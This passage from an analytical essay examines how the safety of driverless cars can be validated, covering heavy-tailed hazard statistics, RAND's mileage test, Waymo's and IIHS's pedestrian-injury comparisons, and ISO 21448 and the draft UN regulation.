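| Miles between hazards after fixing every kind met | None left | 1.01 million |

In the second case, a billion miles of testing and nearly a thousand repairs improve the car by 1%. The sceptic's prediction that extending the system never finishes fits this case much better than the first. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that a heavy tail could defeat a simple process of driving, failing and fixing, though his slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A company with a good log can tell which case it is closer to, because nearly all failures are repeats in the first case and new in the second.

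The table assumes that each repair removes a single hazard, and its results depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that the 100,000 hazards fall into families of 50, and that repairing one member repairs the whole family. A family then causes trouble once every 2 billion miles, so a billion test miles reveal about 39% of the families, and the repairs remove about 39% of the danger instead of 1%. Uber made a broad repair of this kind after Tempe, when it decided to keep an object's past positions.

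Rare hazards are also hard to learn from. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that safety-critical events are so uncommon that almost all driving data contain no useful information about them. A rate estimated from k events has a typical relative error of about 1/√k, so measuring it to within 10% takes around 100 events. If a child runs out in front of one of a fleet's cars once every 10 million miles, collecting 100 examples takes a billion miles. If one training clip in a million shows such a child, a batch of 1,000 random clips has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one, so the model learns nothing about this hazard from almost every batch.

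### Checking a scenario database against a list

Developers can also measure the coverage of a scenario database directly. If they want examples of five types of road user in four types of weather, on six road layouts and at three light levels, there are 360 combinations, and a database with examples of 270 of them covers 75%. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, this method shows which combinations are missing, so engineers know what to look for next. But it measures coverage only of the combinations developers listed. If the list leaves out balls, a database with no balls can score 100%. The score also gives a cyclist in fog the same weight as a child on a dry residential street, unless developers weight the combinations by how often they occur and how much harm they could cause.

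*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggests that a developer could make a "coverage argument" that nearly all cases relevant to safety are either in the data or so similar to cases in the data that the right answer follows from them. Errors on the remaining cases would then hardly affect safety. This is the right thing to try to establish, but it requires knowing how often the remaining cases occur, and when the distribution has a heavy tail, they make up a large share of the total.

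A list can also cover abilities. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, in simulation and on Mcity's test track. Autoware had 6 of the 14 behavioural competencies on their list and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe scenarios. Autoware did badly on both measures, but it makes sense to test both because a system could have a low crash rate and still lack one competency.

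### Miles without a death

A developer could skip the question of what remains unseen and measure the harm directly. If fatal crashes occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a car has to drive far enough without a fatal crash for that chance to fall to 5%, which gives

m = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

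Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance RAND's test requires. That distance alone is not enough to pass, because the test also requires that nobody died and that the system stayed the same throughout. Waymo says on its Safety Impact page that it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

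The second requirement is harder to meet. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars in new areas, puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. The fleet therefore drove about 100 million miles in the next six months. At that pace, a single release would need about 16 months on the road to cover RAND's distance, but Waymo updates its software much more often. Waymo pools the miles from its releases and explains that separating them would leave too few for firm conclusions.

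### Waymo's record with pedestrians

Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. It estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance in the same areas, which makes the reduction 93%. If the estimate of 93 crashes is treated as exact, the usual method for small counts gives a 95% interval for the reduction of about 84% to 97%. According to Waymo, an earlier study of 56.7 million miles, published by its researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found a 92% reduction.

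The human figure comes from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers exclude freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They also raise the human count because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human figure would be about 63 instead of 93, and the reduction would still be 89%. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so the result shows an improvement on existing traffic but not how the cars compare with an attentive driver who slows down near a school.

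The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In a preprint, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read each of the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Sixty-four of Waymo's crashes met that standard, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

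The IIHS study included only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian. The ratio was 0.24, but the interval ran from 0.03 to 1.69, so the data fit both a large improvement and a rate well above the human one. For cyclists, three crashes gave a ratio of 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. This is compatible with Waymo's much better figure for cyclists, which covers five times the distance and counts injuries. The independent evidence for overall safety is strong, but the evidence for pedestrians rests mainly on Waymo's own analysis. The IIHS also had to use Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions.

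Those descriptions can be incomplete. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify whether operators' reports described a crash that someone would report to the police. In 7.5% of crashes with an injury, the model classified the report as not describing such a crash and the written account didn't mention the injury, although the operator had recorded it elsewhere on the form. Jang also found that empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt, accounted for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injured someone. This is a reason for more caution about the general injury figures, but much less so about the pedestrian figure, because an empty car hurts a pedestrian as badly as an occupied one does.

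Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

None of these results separates children from adults, and neither study can adjust for the time of day, which could also matter. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If that is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, they meet fewer children per mile than the average car.

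### How a low total can hide a gap

Suppose that 9 of the 93 crashes expected of human drivers would injure a child and 84 an adult (this split is invented). The table shows what different splits of Waymo's 7 crashes between children and adults would mean.

| Children among Waymo's 7 crashes | Reduction for adults | Reduction for children | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 89% | 93% |
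| 3 | 95% | 67% | 93% |
| 6 | 99% | 33% | 93% |

The published total is the same in every row. In the last row, the cars would be much better than average drivers around adults but only somewhat better around children. Even the advantage around children would be uncertain, because 6 crashes against an expected 9 is consistent with anything from a 76% reduction to a 45% increase.

Researchers could narrow this down. Waymo publishes the identifiers of its crash reports, so anyone can look up the seven accounts and see which ones mention a child. The Santa Monica collision is presumably among them. Police records could provide a benchmark for how often human drivers hit children in the same areas, though the small number of cases would limit the comparison for years.

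Even a perfect count of injuries would miss some gaps. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so the injury record didn't get worse. The record also can't show whether a new release is worse than the last. Waymo's cars injure a pedestrian about once every 39 million miles on average. A release that drives 24 million miles before being replaced would more likely than not injure no pedestrians, and could still injure none if it were slightly more dangerous than its predecessor.

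For this reason, Koopman and Widen argue that beating human drivers overall is only one of several conditions for acceptable safety. They also argue that a car should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups or drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person. The negligence condition is useful because it applies before anyone gets hurt. A human driver who passes a bus with its stop arm out does something wrong whether or not a child is there, and a low crash rate over the rest of the year would not excuse it.

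### Rules that don't require completeness

Under ISO 21448, a developer sets an acceptance criterion, which is a level of remaining risk it can justify as reasonable, and a validation target, which is the amount of evidence that would show the car meets that criterion. The developer doesn't have to prove that no unknown scenarios remain. Suppose the criterion is at most one injury to a hidden pedestrian per 50 million miles. RAND's formula would then give a target of 150 million miles without such an injury. No developer can drive that far before a first release, so the evidence has to come largely from simulation, track tests and more frequent events such as near misses. The quality of that evidence depends on how realistic the simulated children are.

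Koopman and Widen object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry standards focus on reducing risk from identified hazards, an approach poorly suited to an open world. ISO 21448 partly avoids this criticism because it also requires an argument about unknown scenarios, but that argument is only as reliable as the sampling behind it.

The new UN regulation on automated driving systems also does not demand completeness, and it is not yet in force. After the UN forum's vote in June 2026, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July. They have six months to object, and unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027. The United States doesn't belong to the 1958 agreement behind it, so the regulation would not bind Waymo there. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a parallel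 text for countries under a different agreement, which includes the United States.

Both texts require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and set out the evidence in a safety case. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, at a session in March, the co-chair of the group that drafted them said the texts rely more on these duties and on monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This is sensible because a manufacturer could tune a car to pass any fixed test, but it also leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case.

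The engineering association SAE proposed guidance under which a weakness in performance counts as an "unreasonable" risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A manufacturer could use that wording to dismiss a rare error around children as too infrequent to matter, unless the regulator requires it to measure frequency per encounter with a child rather than per mile.

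In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to the monitoring rules that include an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The plan would apply to an event like the San Francisco power cut. The Commission could also ask manufacturers to report, for each release, the total number of failures and the number of kinds of failure that occurred exactly once. An inspector could then use the Good–Turing formula to estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind.
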